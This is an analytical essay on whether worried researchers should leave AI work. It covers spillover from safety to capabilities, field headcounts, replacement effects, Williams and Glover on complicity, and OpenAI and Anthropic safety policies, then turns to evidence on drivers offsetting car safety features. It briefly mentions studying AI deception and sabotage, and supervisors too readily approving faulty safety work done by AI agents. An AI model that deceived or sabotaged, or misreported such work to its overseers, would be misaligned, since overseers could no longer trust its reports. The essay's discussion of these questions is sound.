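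Different people can work on the four long pieces at once, but each piece takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Research that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, and alignment fails even if that research also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares therefore thinks it misses the point to defend a project by saying that it advances alignment twice as much as capabilities. The project may have reduced the time available for the long pieces in order to do work that a larger team could have done later.

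He puts work that relies on observing current systems closer to the parallel end, because many people can make observations at once, and theoretical work closer to the sequential end. He compares theoretical work to Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, where he thinks someone had to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. Sometimes a field needs a new generation of researchers, who learn the existing ideas while young and then find a better way to see the problem. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts any number of people could complete them in five years.

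He therefore judges spillover by the safety gained in return. He is fairly comfortable with theoretical research on how minds pursue goals, even if it might advance capabilities, as long as researchers don't publish the advances most likely to shorten timelines. He is much less comfortable with people at AI companies who speed up capabilities and say that alignment will be easier once they have a powerful system to study.

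In Christiano's terms, Soares is saying that C is enormous for most safety work. If parallel work isn't what limits progress, a month of it is worth far less than a month of calendar time. If A and B are both 10%, costs equal benefits when C is 100. If A is 1% instead, C has to be 1,000 (own calculation).

Christiano disagreed with the premise that alignment advances sequentially while capabilities work can be done in parallel, and said that Soares "doesn't really present any evidence or argument". This is a little unfair, because Soares's examples from physics and mathematics are an argument. But they are a handful of famous cases, and he gives no evidence that alignment resembles them. He also doesn't claim that 25 years is a measured figure.

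One reader of Soares's post pointed out that all his examples were theoretical, and that engineers can divide up their work much more easily, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem because nobody knows what a solution would involve, though large teams could help build one once somebody works that out. The reply is reasonable if alignment needs a new theory. But if a collection of imperfect methods is good enough for systems of roughly human ability, people could use those systems to help align the next ones, and the 25-year pieces might never be necessary.

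Building AGI may also require long sequential steps. If it does, safety research shortens timelines only when it speeds up those steps. A method that helps with the parallel part of capabilities work would do little harm, for the same reason Soares thinks parallel alignment work does little good. The person who raised this point suspected Soares would answer that AGI needs few such steps, if any. That answer is plausible to someone who expects companies to reach AGI by enlarging current systems, but it adds another assumption to the argument.

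The 26-year example also makes lost time look unusually harmful. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years does no harm in this model, and if it is ten years away, alignment fails with or without the spillover. Since nobody knows the date, it is better to ask how much losing time changes the odds. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years. The chance of having the necessary 25 years is then 50%. Bringing AGI two years closer reduces it to 46%, and bringing it one week closer reduces it by about 0.04 percentage points (own calculation). Habryka's highest estimate for ChatGPT was 16 weeks, so a two-year loss would take many projects with large spillovers. A loss of four percentage points would still be terrible if failed alignment means human extinction, but people can weigh it against the benefits of research.

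### Is a year now worth more than a year later?

Both models treat a month of faster progress as a month permanently lost. One participant in the discussion under Conjecture's post argued that some of it comes back. If AI becomes a year more impressive today, companies still need time to build data centres, train staff and develop products, so AGI might arrive only six months sooner. People would lose a year at the current level of AI but gain six months at a later, more capable level. If time at that later level is twice as valuable, because researchers can study more realistic systems and governments take the risk more seriously, the two effects cancel out:

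−1 year × 1 + 0.5 years × 2 = 0

The participant didn't claim that this was the actual balance. They thought faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3, in 2020, and harmful since then, though less harmful than most people assumed. They also thought that most safety work at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to the danger. If so, losing a few months in 2023 to gain a few months close to the danger could have been a very good trade.

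Soares expects the opposite, because he doubts there will be much time near the end. He thinks too many groups will have the key ideas by then, and excited developers will persuade themselves that it is safe to continue. Extra researchers and public attention wouldn't help much if the missing work takes decades.

### What has changed by 2026?

The safety field has grown quickly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and that non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from 100 people to 500. The figures are approximate because the author counted staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader noticed that the author had revised earlier years upwards and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher than the new count. That would mean 900 to 1,200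 technical researchers (own calculation), close to the 1,250 safety researchers in the other 2025 count.

The value of A depends much more on who else counts as an AI researcher. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. The companies that build the most advanced models employ only about 17,000. Another measure is the share of papers at leading machine learning conferences that are about AI safety. A language model that classified the accepted papers put this share at 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2023 figure covers three conferences and the 2026 figure only two of them.

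| Comparison | A | B at which costs equal benefits, if C is 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 604 technical safety staff worldwide and 519,000 US AI developers | 0.12% | 86 |
| 1,250 safety researchers and 17,000 employees of leading AI companies | 7.4% | 1.4 |
| Safety papers among all papers at two conferences in 2026 | 8.3% | 1.2 |

*The first two values of A and all the values of B are own calculations.*

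The lowest figure is the least useful because it compares a worldwide count with an American one, and most of those 519,000 people adapt or run AI systems rather than advance the frontier. If they count as AI researchers, a safety researcher at Anthropic probably advances the frontier far more than the average member of that group, so B must be higher. Combining the smallest A with Christiano's B of 10% therefore understates the spillover. The other two figures suggest that A is near the top of his range, although the 17,000 employees presumably include many who do no research, and the conference papers leave out research that companies keep secret.

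It is less clear whether safety's share of AI research is still growing. A reader of the *Growth Analysis* estimated that the capabilities workforce grows 30% to 40% a year and the technical safety workforce 21%. At those rates, A falls by 7% to 14% a year (own calculation). The conference data show it rising, perhaps because most of the recent growth in safety papers comes from academics outside the dedicated safety organisations.

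A larger field doesn't necessarily make the balance worse. Doubling the number of safety researchers about doubles the spillover, but it should also increase the safety progress made each month. The harm of a lost month is then smaller relative to that progress, so C falls as A rises. The balance gets worse only to the extent that new researchers add less to safety than the earlier ones did.

But C may also be rising, as Christiano predicted, because the fivefold growth in policy and advocacy staff means more people can now use extra time. If C has doubled to 20, a field with A at 7.4% and B at 10% loses about 15% of its benefit to spillover (own calculation). We can't tell from headcounts whether C has doubled, since much depends on whether governments use the time well.

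The participant who expected lost time to be regained made an exception for when dangerous AI is very close. Faster progress then does more harm because companies have little time to slow down again. This exception matters more now that OpenAI has released a model with a "critical" cyber rating. But safety researchers can now study deception and sabotage in real systems, so a month of their work may be worth more than it was in 2023.

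In Soares's model, the exact amount of spillover matters less if AGI arrives sooner. He wrote in his original post that even "decades" was longer than his median estimate of the time left. If he was right, the 25-year pieces were already unlikely to be finished in time, and avoiding a few weeks of spillover wouldn't change that. Delaying AGI by decades would require governments to stop frontier development. However, if the longest pieces take only four years and AGI is five years away, losing a little over a year would still leave too little time to finish them.

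Automated research makes all these counts less reliable. OpenAI already rates GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. When AI agents do much of the work, A should include safety's share of the computing power used for research as well as its share of people. B may rise, because agents are bad at alignment and capabilities research for some of the same reasons, such as poor judgement on questions with no clear right answer. A safety researcher who fixes that fault for alignment has probably fixed it for capabilities too. Automation could also help with Soares's long pieces of work, if AI systems can do in one year the conceptual work he expects to take people 25. But if they speed up only the parallel work and the building of new models, there will be even less time for those long pieces.

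## Who does the work if careful researchers leave?

Less careful people would probably do some of the work, but how much depends on which jobs the researchers leave and whether employers can fill them. Christiano and Soares estimated how much safety researchers help and how much they speed up AI, but didn't consider who would replace a researcher who resigns. Opponents of withdrawal see replacement as the flaw in the idea. They argue that only people who worry about AI would give up a job because it also advances capabilities, so the people who stay, and those who replace the leavers, will on average worry less.

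### The selection argument in numbers

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 research staff, 100 of whom worry about a catastrophe. All 100 resign, and the company replaces them with 100 equally skilled people from a pool in which 2% share that worry. Two of the new hires are worried, so the worried share of the staff drops from 10% to 0.2%, while the company produces about as much as before. The resignations have not delayed the company's AI development and have probably made the company less careful.

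The company may not find enough replacements. This table assumes that everyone contributes equally:

| Vacancies filled | Staff | Worried staff | Worried share | Research output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 50 | 950 | 1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| None | 900 | 0 | 0% | 90% |

The share of researchers who are worried falls sharply in every row, so the case for leaving depends on how much their departure would slow AI progress. If all leading companies lost 10% of their output and progress depended only on that output, ten years of work would take just over eleven. But if capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of progress towards advanced AI, as Christiano thinks, the delay would be under four months (own calculation). If only one company lost its worried staff, its competitors would not slow down.

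The delay is smaller still if the 100 people are safety researchers. If Christiano's guess about spillover is right, the 100 contribute as much to capabilities as ten of their 900 colleagues. If they left and nobody replaced them, capabilities work would slow by about 1%, and the company would have no safety research.

But 2% is probably far too low for safety jobs, because people usually apply for them out of worry about AI. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, the 2023 post against withdrawal, says there are more qualified people who want alignment jobs than there are jobs. If half the replacements were worried, the worried share would fall only to 5%. So an alignment researcher who resigns may make room for another worried person. The selection argument is much stronger against a general rule of withdrawal, because worried applicants would stay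 away too.

Even for ordinary research jobs, 2% may be too low. Readers of the post discussed a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI ending in disaster at a median of 5% and an average of 14%, though few of the people contacted responded. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of disaster cares about the risk at least somewhat, but might not delay a release because of it.

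### Less research, and fewer people to listen to it

The 2023 post also claims that if companies that worry about AI closed or shrank, some of the alignment researchers they employ would have nowhere to work. Those who carried on elsewhere would have less computing power and know-how and no access to the newest systems. The people building those systems would also be less interested in reading the results.

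Nora Belrose writes in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and occasional toy experiments. She thinks this work achieved very little and may have spread misleading ideas. She was arguing against a government pause, but the same point applies to researchers who give up their access to models voluntarily. The comparison is imperfect because the field was also much smaller then. One reader of the post disagreed with her, saying that the best alignment work is theoretical and doesn't need large models.

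The work loses more quality on some topics than others when careful researchers leave. Goodfire's researchers could study hallucinations in Google's open model Gemma without working at Google, but nobody outside Anthropic could have done its pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the company's cooperation.

Researchers who keep their work secret lose contact with colleagues as well as companies. The post quotes someone from MIRI who regretted that the institute's staff had avoided discussing their work even with other alignment researchers, for fear that a useful way of thinking would spread through them to OpenAI. The speaker concluded that MIRI had too little evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

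Finally, the post's author argues that governments take AI risk seriously because leading AI scientists do, and points to the famous names at the top of a 2023 public statement on the risk. If everyone worried about AI stayed out of the field, its experts would eventually agree that there was nothing to worry about, and they would say so whenever a government proposed a pause.

One reader argued the reverse, that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two professors who warn about AI, gain credibility from *not* working at a leading company, whereas people whose salaries depend on building AGI look less trustworthy. The author replied that both men had made their names by publishing ordinary AI research, and that withdrawal would discourage the next generation from doing the same. The reader expected that effect to take decades, but the author thought it could be quicker, since OpenAI raised the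 profile of AI risk within seven years of its founding.

The reader's argument is stronger for alignment work. A scientist who turns down a company job and becomes a professor can still gain the standing that impresses governments. The author's warning applies mainly to people who avoid AI research altogether. Even they may have some influence because, as another reader noted, expert opinion shifts when many talented people refuse to work on something.

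### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams (1973) describes a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George, a chemist in poor health, has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the older chemist replies that if he refuses, the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and is likely to pursue the research with greater zeal.

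Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's welfare. Williams says they must tell George to take the job, and must find the answer obvious, because his family benefits and the weapons research slows down. By the same reasoning, a worried engineer should take a capabilities job that a reckless one would otherwise fill.

Williams objects to utilitarianism without saying outright that George should refuse. He argues that it ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do. Utilitarians accept what he calls negative responsibility, which means that George is responsible for a worse outcome if he could have prevented it and chose not to, even when someone else's decision brings it about. Williams thinks this overlooks the other person, who has plans of his own. He also argues that George can't treat his revulsion at the work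 as just another unpleasant feeling to weigh in his decision, because it is part of how he tells right from wrong. If George learned to see it as separate from his moral judgment, Williams thinks, he would lose his integrity.

Williams's argument about personal responsibility supports a researcher who can't in good conscience build more powerful AI, even if the replacement would be worse. It supports withdrawing from alignment work much less. George's laboratory exists to develop weapons, and the only good he could do there is to develop them slowly. An alignment researcher is more like a chemist who develops antidotes and worries that weapons makers will learn something from them. The argument still applies to the chemist, but quitting would also mean abandoning people the chemist could have protected.

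In Williams's example, it is also certain that someone else will take the job if George refuses, which is rarely true in practice. Suppose George would do 60% as much weapons research as his rival. If the rival is sure to take the job otherwise, George reduces the research by accepting. But if there is only an even chance that the rival will take it, refusing leads to 50% of the rival's output on average, while accepting leads to 60%. Someone who takes a capabilities job to keep out a worse candidate should therefore have good reason to think that such a candidate would otherwise take it.

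### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, examines the excuse. He too starts with a scientist who develops chemical weapons, and observes that a hired killer could use the same excuse, since someone else can always be found to take the job. Unlike Williams, Glover thinks people should decide by looking at consequences, but he argues that those who use the excuse usually forget some of them.

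A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, which a rival with fewer scruples might never do. Refusing on principle also makes weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, an effect the rival would not have by simply failing to get the job. The scientist can then campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. A reader of the 2023 post raised the same concern about people who work on building AGI while calling for a halt to it. A scientist who takes the job in order to do it slowly has to deceive an employer every day, and Glover doubts that people can confine such dishonesty to one part of their lives.

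Glover admits that these side effects aren't always decisive. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have better reasons to accept the job. Williams thought they would make no difference in George's case, partly because George was not well known enough to set an example. Researchers at leading AI companies differ from George because their resignations make the news.

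Glover also addresses the argument that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where each of a hundred villagers has a plate of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's whole plate, he plainly does harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager notices the loss of any single bean, yet all the plates end up empty. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, however small his effect on any one person.

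People on both sides can use this principle. A safety researcher who brings AI closer by a few hours has done a small harm, which counts even if nobody notices it. A careful employee who leaves likewise makes the company slightly less cautious. The principle doesn't apply when the outcome is all or nothing. In an election, for example, one more vote for a candidate who is already winning has no direct effect. Some release decisions may work the same way, since three objectors might stop a launch that two could not. An employee thinking of leaving seldom knows which situation applies.

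One resignation may also lead to others, which would make the effect of the first larger than it appears. Glover calls this kind of process a spiral, as when people sell a currency because they see others selling it. Glover says it is very hard to predict when a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

Glover's main reply to Williams is about people who accept that harm will happen but refuse to be the one who does it. He calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said that lies might fill the world, but not through him. Glover objects that such people keep their hands clean while others will probably suffer as a result, and that they have to assume causing harm is worse than allowing it. He finds their characters admirable but says this doesn't make their decisions right. A researcher who resigns because they can't bear to add to the danger may deserve the same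 admiration, but resigning may not make the rest of us any safer.

### Do worried staff make a difference by staying?

The selection argument assumes that worried employees make a company more careful. Critics give three reasons for doubt.

One argument is that companies will pay for much of this work anyway. A company that loses a researcher whose work helps sell its models has a strong reason to hire another. If that's right, leaving a commercially useful project does little harm, but it also does little to slow AI down. The company might not replace someone who works on problems that customers never see, such as the hidden faults Wei Dai worries about. That research also does less to speed up releases, so a worried researcher may do more good by changing projects than by leaving the field.

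Worried staff may also drift into capabilities work, as Zvi Mowshowitz warned. The selection example doesn't account for this, because it counts worried people regardless of what they work on. If half of the 100 moved from safety to product development, the worried share would still be 10%. One reader of the 2023 post suggested that employees keep asking themselves what they are actually working on, whether they still argue for safety, and whether social pressure has changed their views. This is sensible advice, but people who have drifted may be slow to notice it.

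William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on its Alignment team and then on Superalignment, which prepared for AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he proposes more specific warning signs, including being denied important information, being cut off from power, and watching leaders make bad decisions that nobody corrects. When these signs appear, he thinks the safest default is to leave. He also doubts that people can think critically about the dangers of something they have spent years building, so he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in high-risk decisions.

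The third objection is that worried staff make a company look more responsible than it is. A reader of the 2023 post compared such staff to an environmentalist who joins Shell to promote renewable energy. Critics of the oil industry say that its spending on carbon capture and renewables wins it public acceptance and capital for new oil and gas projects. AI companies could use their safety departments in the same way. The reader doubted that staff can change companies from the inside but knew of no strong evidence either way. Glover's point about respectability suggests that the effect depends on the person. A famous scientist gives a company far more credibility than a junior engineer, and can do it more damage by leaving.

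### What happened at OpenAI

A few worried employees can change a company's policy, as happened at OpenAI. The first draft of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company measures and responds to dangerous capabilities, did not say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be at the "critical" level. According to Saunders, a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release systems rated "high" or "critical" unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and the company adopted it. He remained uneasy because the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers.

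Saunders later resigned because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. By the time Saunders wrote his essay in 2024, "many or all" of the people who had spoken up about critical systems had left too. Leike joined Anthropic to continue his alignment research, so the field as a whole lost less than OpenAI did.

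The people who left had pressed for caution, which fits the selection argument, but they did not leave over spillover. The company's carelessness may have caused their departures, rather than the other way round. Saunders says he left because the company was ignoring his concerns. A company that stops listening to careful employees will lose them, and losing them may then make it more careless.

Leaving also had some influence. OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares, worth millions of dollars in some cases, if they criticised the company. It began to withdraw these terms only after they became public and it came under outside pressure. Former employees could expose the agreements, but Saunders also credits pressure from inside the company, which had to come from people who had stayed.

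OpenAI still took some precautions afterwards. In 2026 it strengthened Astra's protections before releasing it, much as Saunders and his colleagues had wanted, and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the selection argument, that nobody who would stop a release remains. The employees who won the original commitment may deserve some of the credit, since a written rule can stay in force after the people who argued for it leave. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been even more careful if they had stayed.

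### Anthropic's pledge

Companies use a version of the same argument about themselves. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Like the older chemist's advice to George, the reasoning is that if the careful company stops alone, less careful ones will do the work.

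The argument that someone else would do the work is weaker for a leading company than for one employee. An employee who resigns may have a replacement within months, but nobody can quickly replace a company with thousands of staff and its own frontier models. A pause at Anthropic would remove a sizeable part of frontier research and could pressure competitors to explain why they were continuing. But customers and investors might move to those competitors, and Anthropic could lose its influence on what those companies do.

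Anyone in a race can make this argument. Saunders says a company is racing when it justifies a harmful step by claiming that the world is better off if it wins. He doesn't reject such claims outright, but he wants the company to check how close its rivals are, ask how much worse a rival's victory would be, try negotiating, and write down in advance when it would stop. One of his conditions for stopping is a large lead, and Anthropic's new policy keeps that condition. But in a close race, no company may ever have such a lead, and the policy would then never require a pause.

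The change also weakens the selection example's assumption that a company's caution depends only on the share of its staff who worry about AI. People who worried about AI founded Anthropic, and its staff includes many alignment researchers, but it gave up a safety promise under competitive pressure. If competition largely determines what a company does, careful employees achieve less by staying, and less careful replacements do less harm, than the example suggests.

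Belrose also predicts that if some governments impose a pause and others don't, the least safety-conscious researchers will move to laboratories in countries without one and continue frontier research there. Careful researchers would then make up a smaller share of the people doing that research, as they would if they withdrew individually. A government can slow down everyone under its control, which an individual can't, but like an individual, it can't slow down anyone else.

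### If AI systems do the alignment research

If AI agents could plan and run most of a company's alignment experiments, the company would lose little output when a human researcher resigned. This would weaken both the argument that withdrawal reduces the amount of alignment research and any hope of slowing the company down by resigning.

The selection argument could become stronger if each researcher supervises AI agents that do the work of ten people. When a careful researcher leaves, a less careful one may then choose the questions and check the results for all of that work. Many alignment results can't be checked automatically, so a supervisor who accepts the agents' reports too readily could quickly approve a large amount of faulty safety work.

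## What happened when cars, aircraft and medicine became safer?

Safer cars, aircraft and medicine have let people drive faster, fly in worse weather and operate on sicker patients. These extra risks sometimes offset part of the added protection, but seldom all of it. Deaths per mile driven, per flight and per operation have fallen greatly. Total road deaths have fallen less, and more people almost certainly die after surgery now than in 1846, because surgeons perform so many more operations.

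### Do people use up the protection?

The economist Joseph Schumpeter remarked in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that cars go faster than they otherwise would because they have brakes. He was arguing that practices which restrain competition can help an economy grow. He was right about cars, since nobody would take one without brakes onto a motorway, but we can't infer from this how better brakes affect the number of crashes.

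Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), quotes two early views on how drivers respond to safety improvements. In 1938 the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks predicted that drivers with better brakes would learn how quickly they could stop, keep the same relative margin as before, and be no safer. Smeed, a British road researcher, agreed in 1949 that drivers tend to adapt in this way, but he saw no reason why this should exactly cancel the safety benefit.

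Evans puts the question into a formula:

actual safety change = (1 + *f*) × expected safety change

The expected change is what engineers predict if everyone behaves as before. If *f* is 0, people get the whole benefit. At −0.5 they lose half of it, and at −1 they lose all of it. Below −1, the safety measure does harm. A positive *f* means people also became more careful.

| Safety measure or vehicle change | What researchers observed | Value of *f* |
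|---|---|---:|
| Seat-belt laws | No sign of more dangerous driving | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Faster acceleration when crossing traffic | Drivers used up 0.37 of an extra 0.50 seconds | −0.74 |
| Driver education | No measurable effect on safety | −1 |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | About twice as many people hit, relative to use | below −1 |

*The value for acceleration is an own calculation.*

The acceleration figure comes from an experiment on private roads. Drivers in a stationary car judged the last moment they could cross in front of an approaching one. When the experimenters gave them a more powerful car, they accepted smaller gaps and kept only about a quarter of the extra safety margin it gave them. The driver education figure has another possible explanation, because a course that teaches nothing useful also gets an *f* of −1, even if drivers are no more willing to take risks.

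Painted crossings are the most worrying case. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but this explained only part of the difference. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. A later US study by Zegeer and colleagues (2005) covered 1,000 crossings of each kind and found the problem only on busy roads with several lanes, while on two-lane roads the paint made no difference.

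People also respond to visible danger. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to the right, people expected more crashes, but road deaths then fell substantially in both countries.

### Peltzman's study of car regulation

In the mid to late 1960s the US government began to require safety features in new cars, including seat belts for every occupant, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without these features. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths.

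To estimate how many people would have died without the rules, Peltzman fitted an equation to death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers, and projected it forward to 1972. The actual death rate was about the same as the projected one. Fewer car occupants died than the equation predicted, but more pedestrians did, and there were more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers felt safer and drove more aggressively. However, he did not find the same pattern when he compared states.

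LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an economics textbook, shows how a sensible driver could cancel out the whole benefit. In its model, a driver likes "driving intensity", meaning speed and thrills, and dislikes the risk of an accident:

intensity = *S* × risk

satisfaction = (1 − risk) × intensity

*S* stands for the car's safety features. Substituting the first line into the second gives *S* × risk × (1 − risk), which is highest when risk is 50%, whatever *S* is. (The textbook uses an absurdly high risk to make its graphs readable.) If a carmaker doubles *S*, the driver drives twice as intensively and has as many accidents as before. But this result depends on the formula for satisfaction. Other drivers might use some of the improvement to drive faster and keep the rest as added safety. The model therefore shows that full offsetting is possible, but the actual size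 of the offset has to be measured from data.

Peltzman's method attributes to regulation the effects of anything else that changed after 1965 and isn't in his equation. Critics soon attacked his data. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that he had used the wrong death rates and poor proxies. After adjusting the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, Robertson found that regulation had reduced occupants' deaths and had not affected pedestrians. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to support a projection.

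Robertson later used more detailed records, covering 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. In *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), he linked the federal standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts.

Economists have found different amounts of offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the engineering benefits were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, found a large effect but could not estimate it precisely. All these estimates depend on a guess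 about what would have happened to a whole country without its safety rules, and small changes in that guess can change the result.

Peltzman no longer defends his numbers. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He still thinks any regulation provokes some offsetting behavior, and he says most of the remaining dispute is about how much.

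### What seat-belt laws did

Seat-belt laws allow a better test, because US states adopted them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at deaths among people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts can't protect. If belts make drivers careless, those deaths should rise with belt use.

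People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make seat belts look as if they cause deaths. This had misled earlier researchers. Cohen and Einav avoided the problem by using only the changes in belt use that followed from new seat belt laws. These laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points if police could fine people only after stopping them for something else, and by about 22 points if police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

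In one version of their analysis, each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Raising national use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives, depending on the version. That is a large benefit, though well below the government's estimate of 5,536. One likely reason is that careful drivers are the first to obey a belt law, and they were less likely to crash anyway.

Cohen and Einav found no significant effect of belt use on deaths outside cars. Their estimate is imprecise, so they could have missed a modest effect. Even at the unfavourable end of their 95% range, raising belt use from 68% to 90% would cause about 280 extra deaths a year among people outside cars (own calculation), and the laws would still prevent several times as many deaths as they caused. However, when they analysed the laws directly, stricter laws were associated with about 9% more deaths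 outside cars. They called this increase a puzzle, and it disappeared when they measured deaths differently.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia, in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), reproduced the earlier results and added 22 years of data. Over the longer period, the stricter laws were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among car occupants, according to the summary in FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a register of replications. So the seat belt, the most often mentioned example of offsetting, is one of the cases with the least evidence for it.

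### The Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes have a worse record. Hard braking can lock a car's wheels, and the driver can't steer while the front wheels are locked. An anti-lock system detects the locking and releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second, so the driver can brake and steer at once. It worked very well on test tracks, and one analysis of German crash records predicted that fitting it to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

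In the early 1980s, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Random assignment matters because unusually cautious or reckless drivers might otherwise choose to buy the brakes. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* reports that drivers with the new brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no change in the total. The added crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans concludes that the brakes probably reduced harm, but by less than engineers had expected.

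*Improved safety through improved technical measures*, a report on the same project, identifies six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Gerald Wilde, whose theory of risk the trial was testing, writes in his book *Target Risk* that crashes fell after the taxi company began charging drivers for part of the damage they caused. If he is right, the drivers could have driven more safely before the charge but lacked a reason to.

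Other studies disagree about whether drivers change their behaviour at all. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lent six instrumented cars to drivers for two months each, with the anti-lock system on for one month and off for the other. The drivers' speed, following distance, steering and lane changes did not differ significantly between the two months. A month may be too short for habits to change, and people who know that a car is recording them may drive more carefully. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied the records of individual drivers in Washington State and found that neither airbags nor anti-lock brakes significantly reduced collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

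The largest study, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), covers US crashes from 1995 to 2007. It found that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes overall by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks and vans, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. In cars, fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals fell by 13%. Fatal crashes in which the car left the road rose by 9%, and by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads, where the brakes should help most.

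Offsetting may not explain the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes, which was about 28% in the early 1990s and shrank after campaigns taught drivers to keep their foot on the brake pedal. Some had been letting go when they felt the system pulsing. A British study by TRL, a transport research laboratory, found that crashes increased among women and older men with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system, and suggested that some of them might not press the pedal hard enough. Kahane and Dang have no convincing explanation for the crashes that remain. Burton, Delaney and colleagues (2004), in *Effectiveness of ABS and Vehicle Stability Control Systems*, reviewed the earlier research and thought that drivers' responses probably explained only part of the pattern.

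Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, did much better. Kahane and Dang cite an estimate that it cut fatal crashes by 14% in cars and 28% in light trucks and vans that already had anti-lock brakes. Drivers don't have to learn anything to use it and may never notice it working, so they have less opportunity to misuse it and less reason to drive faster.

People who gain a lot from speed may offset more of a safety improvement by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers, who compete for prizes and fame, became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, the safety changes left the number of driver casualties about the same on average.

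### Road deaths since 1921

Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the seat belt that most cars now have. It has three anchor points and holds both the chest and the hips. Volvo introduced it in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent freely. Bohlin then studied 28,000 crashes involving Volvos in Sweden. Some people without belts died at quite low speeds, but nobody wearing one died in a crash below 60 miles per hour.

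Giving the design away removed one obstacle to its adoption, but it didn't get people to wear belts. In the early 1980s about one American driver in seven wore one, more than a decade after the government began requiring cars to have them. Most of the later increase came after states began to fine people for not wearing them.

US government statistics show how far deaths have fallen relative to driving:

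| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1921 | about 13,300 | 24.1 |
| 1966 | about 50,900 | 5.5 |
| 1994 | about 40,700 | 1.73 |
| 2023 | about 40,900 | 1.26 |

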